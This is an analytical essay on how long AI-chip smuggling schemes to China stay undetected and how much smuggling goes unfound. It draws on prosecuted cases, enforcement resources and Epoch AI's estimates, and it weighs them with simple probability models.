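In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, Chung (2025), a former US intelligence officer, argues that much of the information BIS needs is within the government's reach but arrives late or in fragments. Intelligence agencies send BIS one-off reports by email or telephone. BIS has a unit that reviews intelligence on foreign buyers, but he considers it short of resources and underused. Case teams bring the agencies together but then disband. He proposes lending BIS about ten intelligence specialists, which he thinks would make a real difference without a new law or budget.

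This makes "early suspicion" ambiguous, because one part of the government can suspect a company months before the enforcers do. If an intelligence analyst starts to suspect a cloud company in March and a BIS agent hears about it in November, the time to notice, as defined here, runs until November. Some of what critics call slow action would therefore count as slow noticing, and better information sharing would shorten that delay.

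#### Money and people

Federal spending on export enforcement is small however it is counted. Burnham puts the 2025 total at $122 million, without explaining how that relates to BIS's own, smaller budget. By Grunewald and Fist's estimate, smugglers' profits from just three deals in 2024 exceeded that total and were two and a half times what BIS had for enforcement that year.

Burnham prefers to compare the $122 million with the $2.5 billion worth of hardware in the Supermicro case. This makes the gap look twentyfold, but it compares the cost of policing with the price of the goods. Profit is the fairer measure, because smugglers can spend it on hiding. Even so, police forces don't need to outspend criminals. The number of leads BIS drops for lack of staff matters more, and these budget figures don't measure it.

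The small number of officers abroad looks worse. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export control official at the Commerce Department, said in a 2022 interview with *ChinaTalk* that two people carried out inspections in China and depended on the Chinese government to let them do their jobs. Jordan Schneider, who conducted the interview, concluded in 2025 that the United States lacked the capacity for serious data centre inspections. BIS has since received more money and begun hiring.

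A shortage of officers explains why shell companies go unvisited better than it explains why cloud companies do, though. Suppose one officer can make two visits a week, or about 100 a year. The officer could not visit every small trading firm in Southeast Asia that might buy a server, but could visit the region's 50 largest buyers of AI chips and still have half the year for other goods. A front company that buys 8,000 chips a year would probably be among those 50. If nobody visits it, the more likely reasons are that BIS has no list of the largest buyers, lacks the host country's permission or has other priorities.

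#### Legal reach

Punishing smugglers abroad is hard. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a suspect who stays there can generally ignore an American indictment. Treaties with other countries usually require the conduct to be a crime in both places, and diversion may not be a crime in the other country. Burnham argues that prosecutors also face a gap at home, where the rules restrict exports but don't stop Chinese firms from buying the hardware inside the United States, so prosecutors often have to wait for an offence at the border.

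Stopping the supply is much easier than convicting anyone. BIS can send an American seller an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. BIS doesn't have to convince a jury first, and it can enforce the requirement against the seller even if it can't act against the buyer. The letter can't recover chips already shipped, but it can stop new deliveries quickly.

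So when officials suspect a large buyer but send no letter, the limits of American jurisdiction are a poor excuse. They may have better reasons, since a letter can warn the suspect that investigators are interested, and a mistaken one can ruin an honest business. Chung points to a less respectable reason, which is that the Commerce Department has to promote American exports as well as restrict them. He says officials on the promotion side regularly object that broad restrictions would hurt American firms.

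#### Political backing

Members of both parties now suspect that the government knew more than it acted on. Their main example is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Nvidia says BIS never sent it a letter about Megaspeed, and Gioino reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting the company sooner. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records and asked for a list of every such letter BIS has issued since January 2025. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that his committee has also authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17. At the December 3 hearing, Warren asked "why our government let him do that", referring to Huang's sales (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the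 Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Scott's list would be unusually good evidence, because comparing it with the dates when BIS first doubted each buyer would show how often suspicion led to action and how long that took. For now, the political version of the argument consists mostly of accusations, some from politicians who stand to gain from embarrassing their rivals. Burnham worries that Washington might drop prosecutions to win trade concessions from Beijing, but he offers no case in which it has done so.

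#### Closing one company and getting another

Even prompt action may achieve little if smugglers can quickly set up a replacement company. The invented figures below assume that smugglers use one company at a time and start setting up the next only after the authorities close the current one. The percentages are the share of time that chips are flowing.

| Time from first shipment to closure | Replacement takes 1 month | Replacement takes 12 months |
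|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 97% | 75% |
| 18 months | 95% | 60% |
| 9 months | 90% | 43% |

If smugglers need a month to set up a new company, BIS could act four times as fast and barely reduce the supply of chips. If they need a year, the same improvement cuts the supply by more than 40 per cent. Shell companies are quick to set up, so they are close to the one-month case. A cloud front needs premises, staff and a supplier willing to sell it thousands of chips, which should take much longer. Faster action should therefore help most against the kind of scheme the expert had in mind, unless the smugglers keep a second front ready.

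### The cases nobody knows about

Known cases are a biased sample for judging whether officials suspect schemes early, because they include only schemes that somebody noticed. A front company that has run since 2023 without arousing suspicion would appear in no indictment, hearing or news report, so the known cases would look much the same whether there were no such companies or twenty. These cases can show that officials were slow to act on some buyers, but not that concealment is a minor problem.

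Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, does not seem to think his staff already know about most of the big diverters. In a remark quoted in Cotton's letter, he said that his agency catches significant smuggling but that he worries this is "just the tip of the iceberg". Like other officials, he has reasons to make the task sound large, but an agency that wanted to look competent would be unlikely to choose those words.

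### Where the three views part

The expert, the people who argue from size, and the critics of slow action disagree on five questions. Few of them have addressed all five, so some answers below are inferences from their positions.

| Question | Schemes can stay hidden for years | Size gives schemes away | Suspicion comes early, action late |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long do large schemes run? | Years, mostly before anyone suspects | Months | Perhaps years, mostly after someone suspects |
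| How many does nobody ever find? | Possibly many | Very few large ones | Few, though officials fail to stop many they suspect |
| What happens after suspicion? | The company may close, but another can take its place | An auditor visits and settles the matter | Officials hesitate while chips keep moving |
| Do inspections work? | Poorly, against a front with a working data centre | Yes, because anyone can count racks | They could, if officials made them in time and acted on them |
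| Do other signals suffice? | Not against a careful front | Yes, because big installations need power, cooling and service | They raise suspicion well enough, but nobody follows it up |

Each of these answers can be true of a different kind of scheme. An opportunist who resells a few hundred chips may give himself away within months, while a patient front company stays hidden and a well-connected buyer attracts suspicion that nobody acts on. The disagreement is then about which kind of scheme smuggles most of the chips.

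Researchers can measure how long a scheme ran only if somebody found it, so if many schemes are never found, the known ones may be a poor guide to the rest. Even a known case can mislead, because a chip that is missing from a data centre is not necessarily in China. Epoch AI's main uncertainties include how much smuggling nobody has detected and how many of the chips reported as diverted or missing reached China.

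## How long the known schemes ran

Eight cases have enough public documentation to test these views. The dates below come mostly from charging documents or official announcements of the charges, with some from press reports. Hao Global and its owner have pleaded guilty. The other rows give prosecutors' allegations at the time of charging, and "unclear" marks missing information.

| Case | First alleged shipment | First sign of official suspicion | Last alleged shipment | Public charge | Alleged value | What exposed it |
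|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | October 2022 | Unclear; agents searched its office in summer 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Unclear |
| Hao Global, Texas | October 2024 | February 2025 | May 2025 | December 2025 | At least $160 million | Probably a detained shipment |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | October 2024 | Unclear; before the third export | January 2025 | November 2025 | $3.89 million in payments | Unclear |
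| Earthmade Computer, California | 2023, month unclear | Unclear | 2024, month unclear | October 1, 2026 | Over $300 million | Unclear |
| Singapore server fraud | 2023, month unclear | Unclear | 2024, month unclear | February 2025 | $390 million | An anonymous tip |
| Taiwan B300 servers | Unclear | About May 2026 | Unclear | August 24, 2026 | Unclear; profit over NT$600 million | A drugs investigation |
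| Super Micro | 2024 (first purchases) | Unclear | Mid-May 2025 or later | March 2026 | $2.5 billion in purchases | Unclear |
| Megaspeed | Unclear | Reportedly 2024 | Unclear | December 8, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

The last two rows overlap. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the Super Micro charges. The department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) reports that prosecutors added a defendant to that case and alleged that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) identifies the new defendant as a Chinese electronics executive.

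The column on official suspicion has the most gaps. Prosecutors have to prove what the accused did and knew, and they gain nothing by telling a jury when an agent first had doubts.

### When suspicion came

Hao Global, the shell company that Alan Hao Hsu used, is the only case here with rough figures for both how long officials took to notice the scheme (about four months) and how long they then took to stop it (about three). The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* puts the total value of exports, including attempted ones, at $160 million or more. If they were spread evenly over the seven months, more than 40 per cent of that value would have come after officials became suspicious.

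Smugglers are also alerted when a shipment is detained. In a linked case, prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia IT company, directed discussions about a story that might persuade the authorities to release detained equipment.

The ALX Solutions case is the best candidate for a scheme that ran unnoticed for years. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes 33 months of illegal exports by the company, which two people founded shortly after the chip controls began. Investigators counted at least 21 shipments, the latest in December 2024, all to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. If there were no others, that averages one every five or six weeks.

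The announcement does not say when anyone first suspected ALX, but it does say that the December 2024 shipment was falsely labelled and held chips that needed a licence. If agents opened the crates at the time, the scheme went unnoticed for at most 26 months. If they worked out the contents later from paperwork, the limit is closer to 33 months. In either case, an agent could have become suspicious much earlier.

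Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), engineers at Texas A&M University, lean towards the second reading. *5G CATS*, their proposal for checking where chips are, says that investigators reconstructed the ALX and Earthmade diversions from shipping and payment records months or years later. This account fits the evidence in the ALX announcement, which relies heavily on export records and on payments from companies in Hong Kong and China that were not the declared customers. But it describes how investigators built the case, and they may have first become suspicious while chips were still moving.

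In the Tampa case, the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges a conspiracy that lasted 26 months, from September 2023 to November 2025. But the only two successful exports, which together carried 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, both took place between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two later attempts, which involved ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s.

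The Janford conspiracy appears to have lasted two years, but chips reached China during a period of about three months. The shorter figure is the right one here because time to notice is measured from the first illegal shipment.

### A Malaysian official's email

The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces that agents arrested Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, on an indictment. It does not announce a conviction, although some press pages call the case one. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that a grand jury returned the indictment on September 29, two days before the arrest.

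Prosecutors allege that Lui and others bought servers through Earthmade in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China via Malaysia and Singapore. The news site MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that two Malaysian companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. In January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, and in March a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that the servers had gone to a buyer based in China.

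If the allegation is true, a government official had written notice of the real destination about two months after the order, and the payments continued for another seven months. Whether that counts as official suspicion depends on which agency the official worked for and whether anyone told the Americans. Sending the servers on may not have broken Malaysian law. It is unclear when American enforcers first became suspicious, but prosecutors brought the charge at least 21 months after the period in which they say the smuggling took place.

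The scheme may have lasted slightly longer than that, because Rajaraman and colleagues list RTX 5090s among the chips in the case, and Nvidia did not start selling that model until January 2025.

### Found by a tip and by accident

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, after police raided 22 sites. Prosecutors accused one of deceiving a server supplier in 2023 about who would use the equipment, and the other two of a similar deception in 2024. They later valued the transactions at $390 million. K. Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, said the case began with an anonymous tip. He also said the servers had gone on to Malaysia, and that investigators did not yet know whether that was their final destination. The charges alone do not show that any chips reached China.

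Taiwanese officers came across the server trade by chance while pursuing a drugs case, according to *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* (2026), a report by the broadcaster SETN. Prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people on August 24, 2026. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 of the 130 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers intercepted the other 56, which the exporters had declared as bound for Japan (Stan, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, 2026). Some reports count only eight defendants, probably because the ninth faces separate charges of siphoning money from a distributor.

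The scheme ran for at most 14 months before officials noticed it. Nvidia announced the B300, the chip in the servers, in March 2025. The investigation took three months, according to SETN's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026), so it must have begun around May 2026. The actual time was probably a good deal shorter, because Nvidia's partners did not ship the servers in quantity until later in 2025.

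Prosecutors allege that an Nvidia manager, who is among the accused, authorised the release of the chips. The Super Micro indictment also names insiders at the seller. When a seller's staff are part of a scheme, they can cut off one of BIS's main sources of leads.

Sellers have also stopped large orders before anything shipped. According to the Justice Department, in October 2023 a man claiming to act for a Thai company ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing a controlled chip, from a California manufacturer. The order was worth about $170 million, and prosecutors say the real destination was China. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia says the buyers failed its checks and got no GPUs from it. Nvidia can speak only for its own sales. If the order did fail, officials had no illegal shipment to notice, but the public still did not hear of the attempt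 until 2026.

### Did any run for years?

Only ALX clearly shipped for more than a year. Earthmade probably did too. Prosecutors place its shipments in both 2023 and 2024, but those dates would also fit a run of ten or eleven months. The Singapore charges span two calendar years but may describe separate frauds. The alleged buyer in the Super Micro case made purchases in both 2024 and 2025, but prosecutors have precisely dated only a few weeks of diversion. Hao Global and Janford both shipped for well under a year. The Taiwanese scheme probably did as well, and Megaspeed's dates are too uncertain to count.

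None of these cases demonstrably ran for several years without official suspicion. ALX comes closest, with a ceiling just short of three years.

That is weaker evidence against the expert than it sounds, because the law is so new. The offence did not exist before October 2022, so no AI chip scheme could have run for more than 34 months when agents arrested the two ALX defendants in August 2025. ALX allegedly operated for nearly all of that time. The maximum is now 50 months, but only a scheme that began in October 2022 and has never been caught could have run that long, and it would not appear in any table of known cases.

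### Longer records in other goods

Other goods have been smuggled for decades, long enough to show how long a scheme can last. The Russian network mentioned earlier matches the case of Alexander Brazhnikov, a New Jersey businessman, in dates and value. Agents arrested him in June 2014, and he pleaded guilty a year later. Prosecutors described the shipments and the money in detail but said much less about what first led agents to him, so it is unclear from his case how long the network went unnoticed.

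The dates are clearer for ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2017 it admitted sending about $32 million worth of American goods to Iran without licences between January 2010 and January 2016. Reuters exposed the trade in March 2012 by reporting that ZTE had sold a surveillance system to Iran's main telecoms company, and American investigators took up the case.

On those dates, ZTE's trade went unnoticed for about 26 months and ended for good about 46 months after that. ZTE paused the trade when it learned of the investigation, then resumed in late 2013 through another company. This is good evidence for the view that suspicion comes early but action comes late, although two years is not especially early. It also partly supports the 2023 expert, since officials apparently missed the trade until a journalist reported it, even though ZTE was one of the world's largest telecoms suppliers.

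ZTE also resembles a cloud front. It was a real company with a huge lawful business, and its orders for American parts looked normal because most of them were. But the parts came from many suppliers, as in the Russian case, and each supplier saw only a small piece of the trade.

The longest-running known scheme was the network of A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. It began selling centrifuge technology to Iran in about 1987 and later supplied Libya and North Korea. American and British intelligence had infiltrated the network by about 2000 but let it continue while they learned more. In October 2003 they had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts. Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

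Western governments had suspected Khan since the 1970s of acquiring nuclear technology for Pakistan, but took much longer to grasp that he was also selling it. Officials might similarly suspect a chip trader for years without understanding what the trader's company was doing. The comparison is poor in other ways. Khan's status as a national hero protected him, and a customer could go on using his designs indefinitely after one delivery. A Chinese AI laboratory needs thousands of new chips every time Nvidia brings out a better model, so its supplier has to keep taking risks.

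### Slow trickles and fast ones

The older cases also involved far less money. The table divides each sum by the time it covers. It also includes Grunewald and Aird's hypothetical cloud front, which would send 6,400 chips a year to China. Their cost figures imply a price of about $35,000 a chip.

| Scheme | Period | Value | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE's sales to Iran | 72 months | $32 million | $0.4 million |
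| Brazhnikov's sales to Russia | 77 months | $65 million | $0.8 million |
| ALX Solutions | 33 months | Tens of millions | Perhaps $1–3 million |
| Earthmade, January to October 2024 | 10 months | $176 million in payments | $18 million |
| Imagined cloud front | 12 months | $224 million | $19 million |
| Hao Global | 7 months | $160 million | $23 million |

The schemes known to have lasted longest moved goods slowly. Earthmade and Hao Global worked at about the pace of the imagined cloud front, and neither has been shown to have gone unnoticed for even a year. The Super Micro scheme was far faster than any of them. Prosecutors allege that about $510 million worth of the company's servers went to China in roughly three weeks in the spring of 2025, many times what ALX is accused of exporting in almost three years. A scheme that fast can do more damage in a month than a slow one does in total,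 so how long a scheme goes unnoticed is a poor guide to how much it matters.

This pattern gives some support to the argument from size, though a handful of cases cannot settle it. Janford was tiny, yet law enforcement stopped its third export. Investigators may also notice a scheme because of its share of the market rather than its value in dollars. Nvidia's data centre sales came to about $115 billion in the year to January 2025, or about $9.6 billion a month. The imagined front would have accounted for about 0.2 per cent of that, which is easy to miss among legitimate orders.

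## How much smuggling is never found

The eight documented cases leave out every scheme that nobody has noticed. They also include few recent schemes, because those have had little time to surface, and this makes the typical scheme look shorter-lived than it is.

An invented example shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose a new scheme has begun every month since October 2022, and half of them become public after 12 months and half after 40. By December 2026, about 19 of the 25 quick schemes would be public, but only about 5 of the 25 slow ones. Anyone who studied those 24 cases would conclude that about four in five schemes become public within a year and that the average time is 18 months, when the true figures are half and 26 months.

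Old schemes are still coming to light. Epoch AI's April 2026 list of publicly alleged cases did not include Earthmade, because prosecutors did not announce those charges until October. The $300 million worth of servers in that case would hold about 8,500 chips, assuming eight chips per server and the price that Earthmade's owner allegedly paid in January 2024.

### Adding up the allegations

Epoch AI has made the most detailed attempt to estimate how much smuggling goes undetected. Its researchers started with every public allegation of diversion in 2024 and 2025 that gave a usable quantity, excluding attempts known to have failed. They converted the chips to H100-equivalents, counting each newer B200 as about two and a half H100s.

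| Alleged source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 |
| Two Singapore entries, worth $390 million together | 15,600 |
| Brokers and small traders described by reporters | 9,200 |
| ALX Solutions, Hao Global and Janford | 3,500 |
| Published total | about 282,000 |

Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of the total, so any doubt about them matters far more than doubt about the rest.

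Epoch AI's list may also leave out networks that reporters already knew about. Gregory Allen told the House science committee in written testimony that The Information, a technology news outlet, interviewed members of eight smuggling networks in mid-2024. Each network gave evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Only three of the brokers on the list handled deals that large. The other networks may be missing, or they may be selling chips that Epoch AI has already counted under a supplier's name.

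### From allegations to an estimate

Allegations of smuggling can be false or exaggerated. Epoch AI assumes that reporting is about 80 per cent accurate, with a 90 per cent interval of 61 to 94 per cent.

Some diverted chips may also never have reached China. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors value the servers that did at $510 million, but they allege that most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went there. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the servers that reached China. For Megaspeed, its range runs from none to all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in a 2025 audit.

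The last adjustment is for the *share detected*, the fraction of all smuggled chips that ever appears in a charge or a press investigation. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent. Using the middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation:

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All allegations | 282,000 |
| After taking the middle of the ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed | 191,000 |
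| Multiplied by 80% for accuracy | 153,000 |
| Divided by 25% for the share detected | about 610,000 |
| Epoch AI's published estimate by this method | about 530,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation repeatedly drew each input at random from its range, so a hand calculation should come close to its result but not match exactly. The published 90 per cent interval for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million. The low end is below the sum of the allegations because the simulation includes cases where many of them are wrong.

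Epoch AI gives two ranges for the share detected. The main text gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent, with a median of 24.5. The footnote's median matches its range, since 24.5 per cent is the geometric mean of 10 and 60 per cent, a natural midpoint for such a wide range. The geometric mean of 10 and 80 per cent is about 28 per cent. Yet dividing 153,000 by 28 per cent gives about 540,000, which is closer to the published 530,000 than the 620,000 or so that 24.5 per cent gives. The published figures therefore don't show which range Epoch AI used.

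The choice mostly affects the low end of the estimate:

| Share detected | All allegations, with no other adjustment | After the rough discounts above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The share of smuggling that is never found can change the answer eightfold, which no other input to the calculation can do. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compares smuggling to an iceberg. If half of it is hidden, the total is twice the known amount, and if 90 per cent is hidden, the total is ten times the known amount. Feldgoise also says that the known schemes set a minimum, but this holds only if the allegations about them are true. Epoch AI is more careful and says its sum is neither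 a maximum nor a minimum.

### A guess borrowed from tax evasion

Epoch AI's 25 per cent figure draws on detection rates of about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud, not on data about chip smuggling. The researchers think these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because officials who catch a repeat offender can go back through the records and find earlier deals. A company's invoices may reveal years of shipments, whereas officials will probably never learn of drugs they missed at the border.

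That is a good reason to expect a higher share than for drugs, but it isn't enough to estimate how much higher. People who study tax evasion and fraud also have ways to find cases that would otherwise go undetected. Tax authorities can audit returns at random. Economists could study corporate fraud among Arthur Andersen's former clients because new auditors had to examine all of them after the accounting firm collapsed in 2002. Nobody has published the results of random checks on buyers of AI chips.

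Researchers could directly estimate the share of smuggling that is detected by sampling smuggled servers in Chinese data centres. If they read the serial numbers of 100 servers and traced 25 of them to known schemes, the share detected would be about 25 per cent, provided that servers from known schemes were as easy to find as the others. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that the server maker traced one such machine to a sale in Malaysia. However, one machine is too few for an estimate, and outsiders can rarely get into the data centres where the rest would be.

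Dividing by a fixed share also means that uncovering a large scheme raises the estimate of chips still hidden, even though some hidden chips have just become known. If researchers add the newly found chips to the allegations and still divide by 25 per cent, their estimate of hidden chips rises by three times the number found. A big discovery may show that smuggling was worse than people thought, but it also suggests that people are finding a larger share of it.

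The evidence about Megaspeed, the second-largest entry, has changed since April. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia now says it has found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Removing its entry would cut the rough estimate above from 610,000 to about 430,000. But Grunewald also cites a press report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. It is unclear how many of these chips Epoch AI had already counted. If it had counted none of them and the report is right, the number of alleged chips would more than double.

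### Counting the sellers instead

Epoch AI made a separate estimate based on the Chinese resale market. Its method comes largely from Grunewald and Fist, who estimated smuggling in 2024 by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold.

Reporters found about 70 sellers openly advertising banned chips. Grunewald and Fist thought the true number could be half or double that, and used a range of 38 to 150. They assumed that each seller moved between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year per seller, which gives about 118,000 chips a year. Their published median, which also allows for other routes, is about 140,000.

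The assumption about sales per seller is the weak point. Grunewald and Fist say that news reports imply an average of about 200 chips a year for each seller, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would move only 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist assumed a higher average because reporters had described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because large professional operations might avoid reporters. Both reasons are sensible, but most of the 140,000 estimate comes from a judgement about how many more chips unreported sellers move than reported ones.

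For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of sellers to 20–200 because there was less reporting. It also raised the ceiling on sales for the months when the H20 was banned, after the Financial Times reported that one seller had sold almost $400 million of chips. It assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scaled up the total to include the rest. The resulting estimate is about 700,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

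Epoch AI then took a weighted average of random draws from the two methods, giving more weight to the one based on allegations. This produced a headline estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The headline estimate would be roughly a third of China's computing power for AI.

The combined interval is narrower than either of the original intervals because averaging the estimates cancels out errors in opposite directions. The narrower interval is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, which they may not be, since both methods rely heavily on what reporters and prosecutors have uncovered. Someone who thinks one method is sound and the other mistaken, but can't tell which, would need an interval about as wide as the originals.

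### How far three estimates are really three

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives another estimate. Epoch AI dates it to April 2025, but it discusses the Super Micro charges of March 2026, so it must have been written about a year later.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 chips | – | – | about 20,000 to 800,000 chips, for 2024 |
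| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100-equivalents | 312,000 | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The closeness of these figures offers little reassurance, because they draw on much of the same evidence. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from Grunewald and Fist, treating each chip as one H100. Epoch AI borrowed Grunewald and Fist's ranges for sellers and sales. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. Only the part of Epoch AI's estimate that starts from allegations has a different basis, and even that part depends on the borrowed 25 per cent.

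ChinaTalk ran its own simulation for 2025. The Super Micro charges raised its median from 240,000 to 312,000, which shows how much a single discovery can change the estimate. ChinaTalk calculated its overall interval by adding together the low ends for the two years, and then the high ends. The result is too wide for a 90 per cent interval, unless an error in one year always comes with a similar error in the other.

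A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates China's total computing power from the work that its AI companies do. Its estimate, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly matches the total that ChinaTalk reached by counting chips. This match is weak evidence about the amount of smuggling, because smuggled chips make up only about 16 per cent of the chip-count total. ChinaTalk could have doubled or halved its estimate of smuggled chips and the two totals would still have roughly agreed.

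Grunewald and Fist's work also shows how selection can affect a forecast. They considered cloud fronts as well as small sellers, and allowed for between one and ten fronts that each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year. But they gave only a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale in 2024, because nearly all press coverage was about small sellers. The two cases that now dominate Epoch AI's list both involve very large corporate buyers. Prosecutors say the alleged buyer in the Super Micro case began buying in 2024, when reporters were still writing mostly about market stalls and brokers.

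Trade statistics are more independent because they don't depend on catching smugglers. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, another Epoch AI study, Juniewicz finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Such a gap could arise because selling these chips is legal inside China, so importers have less reason than exporters to hide the shipments.

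The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 91,000 H100s at $35,000 each, or about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the lower price per unit of computing power that Epoch AI's Super Micro figures imply. Either number is large for one route, and both are consistent with a total of several hundred thousand. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a free-trade zone, and many servers contain no AI chips.

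Searching individual shipping records finds much less. C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At $35,000 a chip, that is fewer than 400 chips, or about one in a thousand of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in during 2024 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, which excludes mislabeled shipments, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

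### How long a scheme can expect to stay hidden

None of these researchers estimated how long a scheme lasts. The earlier calculation with a constant monthly risk of suspicion also works by the year. If *h* is the chance that officials first suspect a given scheme during any one year, the chance that it remains unnoticed for *T* years is

(1 − *h*)^*T*

| Yearly chance of being noticed (*h*) | Unnoticed for 3 years | Unnoticed for 5 years |
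|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% |
| 70% | 3% | 0.2% |

These rows are illustrations, because nobody has measured *h*. The 25 per cent in the middle row is not Epoch AI's 25 per cent, and the bottom row does not come from Grunewald and Aird's 70 per cent forecast, which was about smuggling in general.

Epoch AI's figure is the share of smuggled chips that *ever* come to public attention, so converting it to a yearly rate requires knowing how long schemes run. Suppose that every scheme runs for a fixed time and then closes by itself, that officials can notice it only while it is running, and that they eventually notice a quarter of schemes. The yearly chance of being noticed, *h*, is then 25 per cent if schemes run for one year, 9 per cent if they run for three, and about 6 per cent if they run for five. Reading Epoch AI's figure as a yearly rate would give a three-year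 scheme a 42 per cent chance of staying hidden, but under these assumptions the correct figure is 75 per cent.

The conversion has two other problems. Epoch AI counts chips, while *h* applies to schemes. If officials catch one scheme that moved 10,000 chips and miss ten that moved 3,000 each, they have found a quarter of the chips but only one scheme in eleven, so the conversion makes schemes look easier to notice than they are. Epoch AI also counts what has become public, and officials may suspect a company long before anyone brings a charge, so the conversion makes officials look slower than they are.

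What happens when several fronts operate at once depends on which question one asks. The chance that officials notice none of *n* independent fronts over *T* years is (1 − *h*)^(*nT*), which shrinks quickly. The chance that at least one front survives unnoticed goes up. Over three years:

| Number of fronts | None noticed, *h* = 25% | At least one unnoticed, *h* = 25% | None noticed, *h* = 70% | At least one unnoticed, *h* = 70% |
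|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 18% | 67% | 0.07% | 5% |
| 5 | 1% | 94% | under 0.001% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.02% | over 99% | under 0.001% | 24% |

If officials notice a quarter of fronts each year and ten are operating, they will almost certainly find at least one within three years and miss at least one other. News of an arrest is therefore poor evidence that no other front has lasted. Even if officials noticed 70 per cent each year, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one of the ten went unnoticed for all three years.

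Real fronts may share a supplier, a shipping agent or an organiser, so they are not fully independent. An investigator who finds one can follow those links to the others. The chance that all the fronts stay hidden is therefore higher than the table shows, and so is the chance that all of them are found. A smuggling organisation that wanted at least one front to survive would do better to keep them unconnected.

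Some fronts are also more likely to be noticed than others. Suppose that half are careful, with a 10 per cent chance of being noticed each year, and half are careless, with a 70 per cent chance. After three years, 38 per cent of all the fronts would still be unnoticed, and 96 per cent of those would be careful ones. If every front faced the average risk of 40 per cent, only 22 per cent would last that long. Most of the fronts caught in the first year would be careless, so an agency could not treat them as typical of all smugglers.

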